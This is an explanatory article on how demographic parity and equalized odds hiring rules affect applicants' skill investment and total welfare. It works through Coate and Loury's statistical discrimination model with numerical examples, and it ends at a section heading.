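# Do demographic parity and equalized odds lower total welfare in hiring when applicants invest in skills?

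## What do the two fairness rules require, and what counts as total welfare?

Demographic parity and equalized odds limit how an employer may use a score when it hires from more than one group. Demographic parity requires the employer to hire the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to hire the same share of each group's capable applicants and the same share of each group's incapable applicants, so that its error rates are equal across groups. The same rules can apply to lending and college admissions.

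Computer scientists have mostly measured how much such rules reduce accuracy or profit. Economists who study discrimination add that people decide whether to train for a job partly based on their chances of getting it. A rule that changes those chances may change how many people train, and therefore how well the employer's hires perform, how much workers gain from jobs and how much they spend on training.

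### One hiring decision

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same kind of job. Some are skilled, meaning that they have already paid fees or spent months studying to become productive in that job. The employer can see an applicant's group but not whether the applicant is skilled. It also sees a score, which is a noisy prediction of skill from a test, an interview or a statistical model. Skilled applicants tend to score higher. The employer picks a cutoff and hires everyone who reaches it.

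Some skilled applicants have a bad day and miss the cutoff, and some unskilled ones get over it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of skilled applicants who get the job. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unskilled applicants who get it. A lower cutoff raises both. The hiring rate, which is the share of the whole group that gets the job, depends on these two rates and on the group's skill rate, the share of its members who are skilled:

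hiring rate = skill rate × TPR + (1 − skill rate) × FPR

In the made-up example below, 60 members of A and 30 members of B are skilled, and the score works equally well in both groups. The employer first uses one cutoff for everyone, then lowers the cutoff for B until B's hiring rate matches A's.

| | Group A | Group B, same cutoff as A | Group B, lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants | 60 | 30 | 30 |
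| Unskilled applicants | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Skilled hires | 48 | 24 | 28 |
| Unskilled hires | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| Hiring rate | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 40% |

### The rules

Under laissez-faire, the economists' term for a market with no fairness rule, the employer sets each group's cutoff to maximize profit. The two cutoffs may differ because an applicant with a middling score is more likely to be skilled if they come from a group in which most people are skilled.

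Demographic parity requires equal hiring rates across groups, so the employer in the example satisfies it by using the lower cutoff for B. The rule has gone by several names. In 1971, Richard Darlington listed a version of it in his writing on test fairness, and computer scientists took it up again around 2009. In economics, *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models affirmative action as the same rule, requiring employers to assign workers from each group to the better job at the same rate.

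Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The rule requires both the TPR and the FPR to be equal across groups, as they are under the single cutoff in the example. They proposed it because they thought demographic parity had two flaws. An employer can comply with parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages hired match. Parity also rules out perfectly accurate hiring when the groups differ in skill. An employer who could see skill directly would hire 60 people from A and 30 from B, which would break the rule. Equalized odds always allows perfectly accurate hiring. Hardt and colleagues also offered a weaker rule, equal opportunity, which equalizes only the TPR.

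They also argued that equalized odds improves the employer's incentives. If an inaccurate score for one group worsens the employer's decisions in every group, the employer has a reason to collect better data. Their argument has no bearing on whether the rule gives applicants a reason to become skilled.

A color-blind rule applies one cutoff on one score to everyone. In the example it coincides with equalized odds, but only because the score works equally well in both groups. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, give a case where a color-blind rule violates equalized odds. In a large majority group, unskilled applicants score around 0 and skilled ones around 1. In a small minority group, they score around 10 and 11, for reasons unrelated to skill. The employer sets its single cutoff near 0.5 to suit the majority, so nearly everyone in the minority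 gets the job, skilled or not. Deleting group membership from the data does not solve this kind of problem, since other features of an application often reveal the applicant's group.

If a score is shifted for one group, an employer can correct it by giving each group its own cutoff. If the score is noisier for one group, separate cutoffs generally can't satisfy equalized odds, because each group has only one cutoff and the rule requires two rates to match across groups. The employer then has to use chance, for instance by hiring some applicants in a middle band of scores by lottery. Equal opportunity requires only one rate to match, so separate cutoffs are enough without a lottery.

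Demographic parity is also easier to check than equalized odds. It requires only counts of applicants and hires in each group, while checking equalized odds requires knowing which applicants were skilled, including those the employer rejected. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done.

### When the two rules conflict

In the example, neither cutoff for B satisfies both rules. If B has the same cutoff as A, the error rates match but the hiring rates differ by 18 percentage points. If B has the lower cutoff, the hiring rates match, but an unskilled applicant from B is twice as likely to be hired as one from A.

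A short calculation shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from an employer who already satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's hiring rate from the other's leaves

difference in hiring rates = (skill rate of A − skill rate of B) × (TPR − FPR)

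which in the example is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 points. Demographic parity holds as well only if this product is zero. So either the two groups have the same skill rate, or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case a skilled applicant has no better chance than an unskilled one, and the employer might as well draw names from a hat.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with mortgages. In their example, 2,000 of 6,000 older applicants and 200 of 2,000 younger applicants would repay on time. A bank that selects 30% of the good borrowers and 30% of the bad ones in each group satisfies every rule, but its selection is no better than random. The bank does better if it selects 70% of the good borrowers in each group and still takes 30% of each group overall. It then meets demographic parity and equal opportunity, but it fails the FPR condition of equalized odds because it selects 10% of the older bad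 borrowers and about 26% of the younger ones.

The result holds when applicants are either skilled or unskilled. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) prove the same conflict in their textbook chapter *Classification* and note that it can disappear when the quality an employer cares about takes more than two values. Most economic models of investment in skills use only two.

### Total welfare, the skill gap and effort

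Total welfare is employers' profit plus workers' gains from jobs minus the cost of acquiring skills, summed over everyone. A dollar to an employer counts the same as a dollar to a worker from any group, though a regulator may prefer other weights. Komiyama and Shimao calculate this total per applicant, weighting each group by its share of the population. Their printed formula adds the training cost instead of subtracting it, apparently by mistake, since applicants in their model pay that cost.

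The payoffs in total welfare follow Coate and Loury. The employer makes a net gain from a skilled worker in the job and a net loss from an unskilled one. Every worker, skilled or not, wants the job, and its value to the worker is the present value of everything it brings compared with the alternative. These payoffs already include wages. A higher wage for the same job would move money from the employer to the worker and leave the total unchanged.

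When total welfare includes the job's value to the worker, lowering a hiring cutoff can raise the total even if it reduces the employer's profit. Suppose a skilled hire earns the employer $10,000, an unskilled hire loses it $10,000, and the job is worth $10,000 to whoever gets it. An unskilled hire then leaves total welfare unchanged, because the employer's loss equals the worker's gain. Lowering the cutoff for B brings in 4 more skilled workers and 14 more unskilled ones. The employer's profit falls from $500,000 to $400,000, workers gain $180,000, and the total rises by $80,000. If an unskilled hire instead loses the employer $20,000, the same change lowers the total by $60,000. Even before anyone changes their behavior, the effect on total welfare therefore depends on how costly a bad hire is compared with what the job is worth to the worker.

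The skill gap is the difference between the groups' skill rates, which is 30 points in the example. Effort means how many applicants pay the cost of becoming skilled and how much they pay in total. It depends on the incentive to invest, which equals the value of the job to the worker multiplied by (TPR − FPR). At the common cutoff, this incentive is $10,000 × 0.60, or $6,000, so an applicant who can acquire the skill for less than that has reason to do so.

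These three measures need not move together. The skill gap closes if B catches up, but it also closes if A's skill rate falls to B's level. Coate and Loury warn in a footnote that an equal-rate rule could end employers' low opinion of one group by lowering their opinion of the other, leaving both groups worse off. The gap can also widen while both groups improve, as it would if A's skill rate rose from 60% to 75% and B's from 30% to 40%.

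A rule that reduces effort does not necessarily reduce total welfare, because effort is itself a burden that counts against welfare. A laxer cutoff may discourage training and still raise total welfare if the additional jobs are worth enough to the people who get them. Conversely, a stricter cutoff may persuade more people to train while fewer of them get jobs, so applicants put in more effort for a smaller total gain.

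### Why skills cannot be held fixed

The $80,000 gain above assumes that B still has 30 skilled members after the employer lowers its cutoff. But at the lower cutoff, a skilled applicant from B gets the job 93% of the time and an unskilled one 40% of the time, so the incentive to invest drops from $6,000 to about $5,300. Applicants whose training would cost between those two amounts used to pay for it and now have no reason to. With fewer skilled people in B, the lower cutoff no longer produces a 56% hiring rate, so the employer has to adjust it again, which changes the incentive again. The welfare figure and the skill gap in the table therefore no longer hold.

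A lower cutoff can also make training more attractive, because applicants have no reason to train if nobody gets the job or if everybody does. If B had faced a cutoff so high that only 26% of its skilled applicants and 1% of its unskilled ones got the job, the incentive to invest would have been $2,500, and lowering the cutoff would have increased it.

This feedback also affects the conflict between the two rules. They are compatible when the groups have equal skill rates, and the employer's cutoffs partly determine those rates when applicants choose whether to train. A rule could therefore remove the conflict by equalizing skill rates, or worsen it by widening the gap between them.

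Much of the literature on fairness rules assumes that a decision maker's actions cannot influence the outcome it is trying to predict, as Barocas and colleagues state in their chapter. Under this assumption, Hardt and colleagues compared rules on data about American credit scores and found that a single cutoff earned a lender more than equalized odds, which earned it more than demographic parity. This ranking describes a lender's profit on a given set of borrowers. It cannot be extended to total welfare in a job market because it leaves out the borrowers' own gains and any change in who repays.

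Recent work often takes the same approach. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) studies the trade-off between equalized odds and the usefulness of a model's predictions. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a study of algorithmic hiring, compares the best policy with and without demographic parity, using simulated candidate values. Such comparisons are a reasonable guide when applicants cannot react to a rule, for example because the employer introduces it after they have finished their training, but a poor one when the rule stays in place long enough for people to expect it.

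In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) let decisions change the population. In their lending model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Requiring equal lending rates or equal TPRs could raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's average score. Under a mild assumption, a lender that maximized profit never lowered it. However, the borrowers make no choices, and their scores change only after the loan. In hiring, the change comes earlier, when applicants consider the cutoff they expect to face and decide whether the skill is worth the investment.

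## Why do employers set different cutoffs, and how do applicants respond?

Coate and Loury built their model around this decision. Many identical employers face a larger number of workers from two groups, and events follow a fixed order:

1. Each worker starts out unskilled, with a personal cost of becoming skilled, which may include the effort of learning good work habits.
2. Each worker decides whether to pay that cost.
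3. Chance matches workers with employers.
4. The employer sees each worker's group and score.
5. The employer decides who gets the job, and both sides receive their payoffs.

Every worker in the model has a job, and the employer decides whom to move into a more demanding one that everybody prefers. This decision works the same way as hiring. The employer can fill as many of these jobs as it likes. Coate and Loury fixed the pay at the same level for both groups because unequal wages for the same work are illegal and fairly easy to detect, while unequal access to good jobs is harder to see.

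Both groups have the same range of training costs, and the score works equally well for both. Any gap between them must therefore come from what employers and workers expect of each other.

A numerical example, adapted from a footnote in Coate and Loury, helps in following the steps. Group A makes up 95% of applicants and group B the other 5%. Training costs range evenly from 0 to 1 in each group, so 30% of people could train for 0.3 or less. The job is worth 0.7 to a worker. The employer gains 1 from a skilled hire and loses 1.5 from an unskilled one. The score comes from a test with only three results:

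| Test result | Skilled applicants | Unskilled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 0% |
| Unclear | 30% | 20% |
| Fail | 0% | 80% |

### The employer's cutoff

In the example, a pass proves that an applicant is skilled and a fail proves the opposite, so the employer has to think only about unclear results. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the test result with how common skill is in the applicant's group:

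chance of being skilled = (π × q) / (π × q + (1 − π) × u)

Here π is the share of the group that the employer believes is skilled, q is the share of skilled applicants who get this score, and u is the share of unskilled applicants who get it. If the employer believes that 56% of a group is skilled, an applicant from that group with an unclear score has a 66% chance of being skilled. If it believes that 49% is skilled, the chance is 59%. The employer breaks even at 60%, since a 60% chance of gaining 1 offsets a 40% chance of losing 1.5. It therefore hires applicants with unclear scores from the first group but not from the second. The chance is exactly 60% when the employer believes that half of the group is skilled.

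The same reasoning works for a score with many values. The employer hires an applicant if

q / u ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (loss from an unskilled hire / gain from a skilled hire)

Coate and Loury assume that the ratio q/u rises with the score, so that a higher score is always better evidence of skill. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that this assumption does not restrict the model, because one can always relabel the scores in order of that ratio. The employer then does best by setting a cutoff score, which is lower for a group when the employer believes more of its members are skilled. An employer with no dislike of either group will still set different cutoffs if it believes their skill rates differ.

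### The applicant's decision

Workers train if the cost is no higher than the incentive to invest. In the example, that incentive is 0.7 × (TPR − FPR), and it depends on which test results the employer accepts:

| Who gets the job | TPR | FPR | Incentive to invest | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Those who pass | 70% | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Those who pass or are unclear | 100% | 20% | 0.56 | 56% |
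| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The last two columns match because costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an incentive of 0.49 covers the costs of 49% of people.

As the employer lowers its cutoff, the incentive to train first rises and then falls. Each small reduction adds hires with scores just below the old cutoff. If such scores are more common among skilled applicants, the TPR rises by more than the FPR, and training becomes more worthwhile. Once the cutoff reaches scores that are more common among unskilled applicants, the FPR rises by more and the incentive weakens. The incentive is therefore strongest when the cutoff is at a score that is equally common among skilled and unskilled applicants.

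The employer has no reason to set its cutoff where the incentive to train peaks, because workers have already trained or not by the time it sees their scores. It picks the most profitable hires. With a finely graded score, its cutoff lies below the peak if it believes that a group's skill rate exceeds loss / (loss + gain), and above the peak if it believes the rate is lower. A slightly lower cutoff would therefore encourage training in a group with a low skill rate and discourage it in a group with a high one. With only three possible test results, the cutoff moves in jumps, but the pattern is similar. Accepting applicants with unclear results raises the incentive from 0.49 to 0.56, and also accepting some who fail would reduce it again.

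### Where the two responses meet

In equilibrium, each side's behavior confirms what the other expects. Coate and Loury find the equilibria by plotting the skill rate against the cutoff. The employer's curve slopes downward because employers set a lower cutoff when they believe more people are skilled. The workers' curve is hump-shaped because their incentive to invest in skills first rises and then falls as the cutoff rises. Each point where the curves cross is an equilibrium.

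In the example, three different employer beliefs about a group turn out to be correct. If employers believe that 56% of the group is skilled, they accept applicants with unclear test results, and 56% train. If they believe that 49% is skilled, they accept only applicants who pass, and 49% train. If they believe that exactly 50% is skilled, they are indifferent about applicants with unclear results. If they happen to hire one in seven of those applicants, the incentive to train is 0.50 and half the group trains.

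Two groups can end up at different crossings. Employers judge each group on its own skill rate and the number of jobs is unlimited, so the groups could, as Fang and Moro put it, live on separate islands. For example, 56% of group A and 49% of group B can be skilled even though the two groups started out identical. Employers would then be right that a smaller share of B is skilled, but wrong to infer that members of B are less able or find training harder.

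Coate and Loury prove that if the workers' hump-shaped curve rises above the employer's curve at any cutoff, there are at least two equilibria in which some people train. This happens when workers value the job enough, or when the employer gains enough from a skilled hire relative to what it loses on an unskilled one. Their general model also has an equilibrium in which nobody trains because nobody expects to get the job. That equilibrium doesn't arise in the example because employers always hire anyone who passes.

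However, the example has several equilibria only if the job is worth between 0.625 and about 0.714 to a worker. If it were worth 0.60, at most 48% of a group would train, and employers would accept only those who pass. If it were worth 0.75, more than 52% would train even under the strict cutoff. Employers would then accept unclear results too, and training would rise to 60% in both groups. A fairly small change in the value of the job can therefore rule out a self-fulfilling gap.

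To find out which equilibria would last, Coate and Loury let employers adjust their beliefs. Employers set a cutoff based on their current belief, the next cohort of workers responds, and employers take that cohort's skill rate as their new belief. If employers start by believing that 52% of the group is skilled, they accept unclear results and the next cohort's skill rate is 56%. If they start at 48%, they accept only those who pass and the next cohort's rate is 49%. The equilibria at 49% and 56% are stable because small errors in employers' beliefs correct themselves. The one at 50% is unstable because the slightest error moves the group to 49% or 56%. On the graph, a crossing is stable if the employer's curve is steeper there than the workers' curve.

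The farther group B is from the unstable point, the more employers' opinion of B must rise for the group to leave the lower equilibrium. Here it would have to rise by only one percentage point, from 49% to 50%, for the next cohort to reach 56%. If the job were worth 0.64, the lower equilibrium would be at about 45%, and employers' opinion would have to rise by about five points.

### Why no single employer can close the gap

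An employer that wanted to help group B could start hiring applicants from B whose results are unclear. Of 100 applicants from B, 49 are skilled and 51 are not, and on average about 15 of the skilled and 10 of the unskilled get an unclear result. Hiring all of them would earn the employer 14.7 from the skilled workers and lose it 15.3 on the unskilled ones, a net loss of 0.6. The loss would continue because workers do not know which employer they will meet, so one employer's leniency gives them almost no additional reason to train.

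If all employers did the same and workers expected it, B's skill rate would rise to 56%, and each employer's profit per 100 applicants from B would rise from 34.3 to 42.8. But an employer that acted alone would lose money, so Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to coordinate or a government would have to intervene. They add that a single large employer is in a different position, since its own workers would respond to its promotion standards. It would try different standards to test its beliefs if it understood the mechanism, but might never do so if it attributed B's low skill rate to lower ability.

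Individual workers can't solve the problem either. A worker who trains improves their own chances and makes their group look slightly better to employers, but the second benefit goes to the rest of the group. Fang and Moro identify this spillover as the main reason the model has more than one equilibrium.

In Coate and Loury's model, a grant for each person who trains would help a group escape statistical discrimination, the use of group membership to predict an individual's productivity. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) is therefore too strong for this model when it describes such discrimination as a kind of poverty trap that the affected group cannot escape even with the resources to invest in skills. Extra income alone would not help if training still paid off too little, but in the example, a grant of just over 0.01 would lift B's skill rate above 50%, and employers would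 change their cutoff. Coate and Loury agree that such a grant would work, but they assume that a government cannot observe who has really made the effort any better than employers can.

### The market with no rule

Without a fairness rule, group A is at the higher stable equilibrium and group B is at the lower one. The amounts in the table are averages over all members of each group, including those who are not hired.

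| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the job | Pass or unclear | Pass only |
| Skill rate | 56% | 49% |
| TPR | 100% | 70% |
| FPR | 20% | 0% |
| Hiring rate | 64.8% | 34.3% |
| Employers' profit | 0.428 | 0.343 |
| Value of jobs to workers | 0.454 | 0.240 |
| Cost of training | 0.157 | 0.120 |
| Total welfare per head | 0.725 | 0.463 |

Weighted by the size of the groups, total welfare is 0.712 per applicant.

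The skill gap is only 7 points, but the gap in hiring rates is 30.5 points. Most of the hiring gap comes directly from the stricter cutoff. If employers accepted unclear results from B's current applicants, B's hiring rate would be 59.2%, and the hiring gap would shrink to the 5.6 points caused by the difference in skill. A small difference in skill can produce a large difference in hiring rates if it puts two groups on opposite sides of the employer's break-even point.

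Coate and Loury show that whenever a group has several equilibria, both workers and employers do better in the one with the higher skill rate. Workers face a lower cutoff, which improves their chances whether or not they train. Employers choose from a more skilled pool and could still keep the old cutoff. In the example, people in B would spend more on training at the higher equilibrium, but the extra jobs would be worth far more to them than the extra cost.

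Moving B to A's equilibrium would add 0.262 per member of B. Because B is small, total welfare would rise only from 0.712 to 0.725 per applicant. Group A would lose nothing, though this depends on fixed wages and unlimited jobs. Fang and Moro describe later models, with wages that adjust, in which the groups' interests conflict.

These models also don't determine which group ends up at the lower equilibrium. Either could, since the groups start out identical. Fang and Moro note that most such models are meant to explain why inequality persists, and implicitly leave its origin to be explained by history.

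### Gaps that do not come from self-fulfilling beliefs

Economists usually credit the theory of statistical discrimination to two papers from the early 1970s, one by Edmund Phelps and one by Kenneth Arrow. Fang and Moro stress that the two give different explanations. Arrow explained how a gap could arise between identical groups, while Phelps started from groups that already differ, either in average skill or in how accurately employers can measure it.

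Coate and Loury's model follows Arrow's. In Arrow's version, the employer pays to find out whether each worker is skilled, and competition sets wages. If a test costs 1 and a skilled worker produces 10, an employer that tests a group in which half are skilled needs two tests to find each skilled worker and can pay that worker 8. If only a quarter are skilled, it needs four tests and can pay only 6, which gives members of that group less reason to train. Fang and Moro point out that unskilled workers who take the test in Arrow's version end up with nothing, so they should prefer an unskilled job with a wage. Coate and Loury avoid this problem by fixing wages.

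Phelps's model is about prediction. The employer estimates a worker's productivity as a weighted average of the worker's own score and the average of the group:

predicted productivity = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

The weight r is the reliability of the score, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences in productivity. If one group has a lower average, its members get a lower prediction than members of the other group with the same score.

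If two groups differ only in how reliable their scores are, the noisier score hurts workers who score above the group average and helps those who score below it. Suppose both groups average 50, with r = 0.8 in one and r = 0.5 in the other. For a worker who scores 70, the prediction is 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. For a worker who scores 30, it is 34 in the first and 40 in the second.

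Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, argued that this is not economic discrimination. If employers pay workers their predicted productivity, the gains and losses cancel out, and groups with equal average productivity receive equal average pay. They also pointed out that, contrary to a common reading, most of Phelps's paper assumes the same measurement error for black and white workers but more variation in ability among black workers, which makes the score more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college admission test, predicted black students' grades less reliably.

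The cancellation does not carry over to hire-or-reject decisions. Predictions for the group with the noisier score lie closer to that group's average, so fewer of its members get the job when the employer hires only people predicted to be well above average, and more do when the employer also accepts people predicted to be somewhat below average.

A noisier score also gives applicants less reason to train. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers choose to invest in proportion to r. A group with r = 0.5 invests five-eighths as much as a group with r = 0.8. The gap arises even though employers' beliefs are correct and the group has no better equilibrium to move to.

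Differences in accuracy may result from earlier choices. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) models buyers who choose sellers partly by their ratings. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains that ratings gain information only from sales, so if buyers avoid sellers from one group, good ratings for that group become less informative, and buyers have more reason to avoid it. Identical groups can therefore diverge even if no one invests in skills. If sellers could also invest in quality, those in the favored group would have a stronger incentive to do so, which would reinforce the gap.

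In Coate and Loury's model, a single cutoff would treat both groups alike because it gives them the same incentive. It works less well if the cutoff that best motivates one group differs from the one that best motivates the other. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) analyzes such a case with one cutoff for everyone. For some parameter values there are two stable equilibria, and in each, one group reaches its best skill rate while the other's rate stays low. A more balanced equilibrium between them is unstable.

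Employers may also be mistaken about a group. Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could survive competition, since an employer with more accurate beliefs would earn more. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, allow for them and study how better information about individuals affects a group's average pay. Better information helps employers match workers to tasks, which never lowers a group's average pay. It also reduces the effect of wrong beliefs, which raises the pay of a group that employers underrate and lowers the pay of one they overrate. In Coate and Loury's equilibrium, employers already know B's true skill rate, so there is no such error to correct.

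Finally, training may cost one group more, for example because its schools are worse. Coate and Loury draw a lower hump for such a group, so its skill rate is lower even at its best equilibrium. If B's costs ranged evenly from 0 to 1.2 instead of 0 to 1, only 47% would train even if employers accepted applicants with unclear results. So employers would accept only those who pass, and B would settle at 41%.

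Employers may not be able to tell from their records which explanation is correct. Suppose 49% of B's members have a training cost of 0.49 or less, but almost nobody in B has a cost between 0.49 and 0.56. Employers would then see the same skill rate, test results and hiring rate for B as in the table. But if they all began to accept unclear results, B's skill rate would stay below 50%, and employers would lose money on those hires and return to the strict cutoff as soon as they were free to. With evenly spread costs, the same change would raise B's skill rate to 56%, and employers would have no reason to go back.

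## What does demographic parity do to effort and welfare?

Under demographic parity, employers can no longer hold B to a strict cutoff and A to a lenient one. In the example, they hire 64.8% of A and 34.3% of B, and the rule requires them to equalize these rates. They can hire more from B, fewer from A, or both. Depending on what they choose and how applicants respond, B may catch up with A, fall further behind or pull A down.

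Coate and Loury study this rule because a regulator can enforce it by counting hires. A color-blind rule would give both groups the same incentive to train, but to enforce it a regulator would have to see everything the employer knew about each applicant. They compare this to the difficulty an outsider would have judging whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

### The cheapest way to comply

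Write λ for A's share of all applicants. The employer now chooses its two cutoffs together, to maximize

λ × (profit per applicant from A) + (1 − λ) × (profit per applicant from B)

subject to

hiring rate of A = hiring rate of B

where the profit per applicant from a group is π × TPR × gain − (1 − π) × FPR × loss.

Economists solve such problems by putting a price on the constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier and written γ here. It measures how much profit the employer would gain if the rule let the two hiring rates differ a little. Coate and Loury show that the employer behaves as if it paid a tax of γ/λ on each hire from A and received a subsidy of γ/(1 − λ) on each hire from B. No money changes hands, but the employer's test for hiring an applicant changes. For B it becomes

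q / u ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (loss − subsidy) / (gain + subsidy)

and for A

q / u ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (loss + tax) / (gain − tax)

The subsidy lowers the cutoff for B and the tax raises the cutoff for A. If B is a small group, the subsidy is large and the tax is small, so nearly all of the change is in B's cutoff.

In the example, 9,500 of the 10,000 applicants belong to A and 500 to B. To narrow the hiring gap by one percentage point, employers can hire 5 more people from B or reject 95 more from A. Once they have hired everyone in B with a pass or an unclear result, only applicants who failed the test remain in B. Each of them is unskilled and loses the employer 1.5, so employers lose 7.5 by hiring 5. They would lose about 13.4 by rejecting 95 applicants from A with unclear results, since each of those earns the employer 0.14 on average. Employers therefore keep A's cutoff unchanged and hire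 some of the applicants from B who failed. The implicit subsidy is 1.5 per hire from B, and the implicit tax is 0.08 per hire from A. If B made up more than about 8.6% of applicants, employers would lose less by rejecting people from A.

### When parity closes the gap

A higher cutoff lowers a group's hiring rate because fewer applicants reach it, but it may also raise the rate by persuading more people to train, since skilled applicants score better. Coate and Loury prove that parity ends a self-fulfilling gap if a higher cutoff always lowers the hiring rate, even after people adjust their training. Each hiring rate then corresponds to only one cutoff, so employers who hire both groups at the same rate must be using the same cutoff for both. The groups therefore have the same incentive to train and the same skill rate. A regulator could then lift the rule and employers would not change their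 behavior.

They turn this condition into a rule of thumb. Parity will close the gap if the test says little about who has trained, or if the skill is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is at its strongest. When training costs range evenly from zero upward, either of two facts is enough:

- the worst score is less than twice as common among unskilled applicants as among skilled ones;
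- the strongest possible incentive to invest is below the average training cost.

For another common cost distribution, the exponential, the limit in the first of these is about 8.4 instead of two.

A variant of the example meets the condition on costs. In it, an employer loses 1 instead of 1.5 on an unskilled hire, and the job is worth 0.55 to a worker. The strongest incentive to train is 0.44, less than the average training cost of 0.5. Employers accept unclear results from any group with a skill rate of at least 40%, so without a rule, A can be at 44% and B at 38.5%. Under parity, employers at first hire about 9% of the applicants from B who fail the test, but the training rate in B's next cohort still rises to just over 40%. From then on, employers would accept unclear results from B even without the rule, and B would rise to 44%.

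The main example meets neither part of the rule of thumb. Its strongest incentive is 0.56, above the average cost of 0.5, and no skilled applicant fails the test.

### The patronizing equilibrium

In the main example, employers who comply with parity hire everyone from either group who passes or gets an unclear result. They also hire enough of the failing applicants from B to make the hiring rates equal. The share they need is

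share of failing applicants hired = (skill rate of A − skill rate of B) / (1 − skill rate of B)

With skill rates of 56% and 49%, employers hire 13.7% of failing applicants from B. Because workers in B can now get the job even if they fail, training adds less to their chance of being hired. Their incentive to train is 0.56 × (1 − 0.137), or 0.483, so the next cohort's skill rate is 48.3%. Employers then have to hire a larger share of those who fail, and the skill rate drops to 47.7%, then 47.1%. The decline stops at 44%, where employers hire 21.4% of failing applicants from B.

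Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that B is less skilled than A, so they use a lower cutoff for B to hire from both groups at the same rate. The lower cutoff, in turn, keeps B less skilled.

The rule also permits an equilibrium in which 56% of each group is skilled, but that equilibrium is unstable. If employers came to believe that only 55% of B was skilled, they would have to hire a few failing applicants from B. The next cohort of B would then train at a rate of 54.8%, and the rate would keep falling toward 44%. In a market with no rule, the same mistake would correct itself. Strict parity can therefore open a gap between groups that started out equal.

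In this type of example, parity lowers B's skill rate below its no-rule level if the two no-rule skill rates add up to more than 100%, as 56% and 49% do. That is more likely when the job is worth a lot to workers or the test is accurate. An accurate test encourages training because unskilled applicants rarely pass it. Employers remove much of that incentive when they hire people who fail.

A patronizing equilibrium can also leave B more skilled than before. If the job were worth 0.64 and B made up 1% of applicants, parity would raise B's skill rate from 44.8% to 48.8%. Employers would still regard B as too unskilled to accept its applicants with unclear results voluntarily. If the regulator lifted the rule, B's skill rate would return to 44.8% and B would lose its gains in jobs.

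Coate and Loury also show that a patronizing equilibrium does not require a test with three results. Suppose that at some cutoff below the one that best motivates training, raising the cutoff would increase the hiring rate. Then, for some range of payoffs, a patronizing equilibrium exists whenever the minority is small enough. They prove only for the three-result example that a market would end up in this equilibrium. They call the circumstances in which parity succeeds and those in which it fails equally plausible, but they have no data on which are more common. Carlin, Kidd and Pot's laboratory study, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (2007), easily reproduced the good equilibrium, but subjects invested more than the patronizing equilibrium predicts.

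Researchers also dispute the argument's premise that a group facing discrimination has less reason to train. *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) cites research by Neal and Johnson that finds that Black Americans have stronger incentives to acquire skills than white Americans, contrary to standard models. Fang and Moro had earlier questioned what such evidence can show. Such studies measure the returns to schooling or test scores, while the models concern effort that employers and researchers cannot observe. Among people with the same schooling, members of the disadvantaged group might put less effort into learning even if each additional year of school raised their pay more than it raised other people's.

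### Less effort, slightly more welfare

Parity changes nothing for group A in the example. For group B, the averages per member are:

| Group B | No rule | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the job | Pass only | Pass, unclear and 21.4% of those who fail |
| Skill rate | 49% | 44% |
| TPR | 70% | 100% |
| FPR | 0% | 37.1% |
| Hiring rate | 34.3% | 64.8% |
| Employers' profit | 0.343 | 0.128 |
| Value of jobs to workers | 0.240 | 0.454 |
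| Cost of training | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| Workers' gain after training costs | 0.120 | 0.357 |
| Total welfare per head | 0.463 | 0.485 |

B's workers gain 0.237 per head and employers lose 0.215. Total welfare across both groups rises about 0.15%, from 0.7117 to 0.7128 per applicant, even though fewer people train and the skill gap widens from 7 to 12 points. B's workers gain slightly less from the additional jobs than employers lose, so the net gain comes from the 0.023 per head that workers save on training.

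If B's skill rate had stayed at 49%, parity would have raised total welfare in B to 0.587 per head, but the drop in applicants' effort eliminates about four-fifths of that gain. B also ends up far below the 0.725 per head it would have at A's equilibrium.

The small overall gain depends on the stakes for the employer. Suppose those stakes double, so that a skilled hire earns the employer 2 and an unskilled one loses it 3. Nobody's behavior changes, because the employer's cutoffs depend on the ratio of gain to loss and workers care only about the value of the job and their chances of getting it. But the employer's loss on B doubles to 0.430 per head, while the workers' gain is still 0.237. Demographic parity then lowers total welfare from 1.135 to 1.126 per applicant, or by about 0.85%.

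With the loss from an unskilled hire fixed at 1.5 times the gain from a skilled one, parity raises total welfare if that gain is below about 1.10 and lowers it if the gain is higher. An analyst who ignored applicants' responses and assumed that B's skill rate would stay at 49% would put this threshold at about 2.37. For any gain between the two values, the analyst would wrongly conclude that parity raises total welfare.

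### The size of the group and the strictness of the rule

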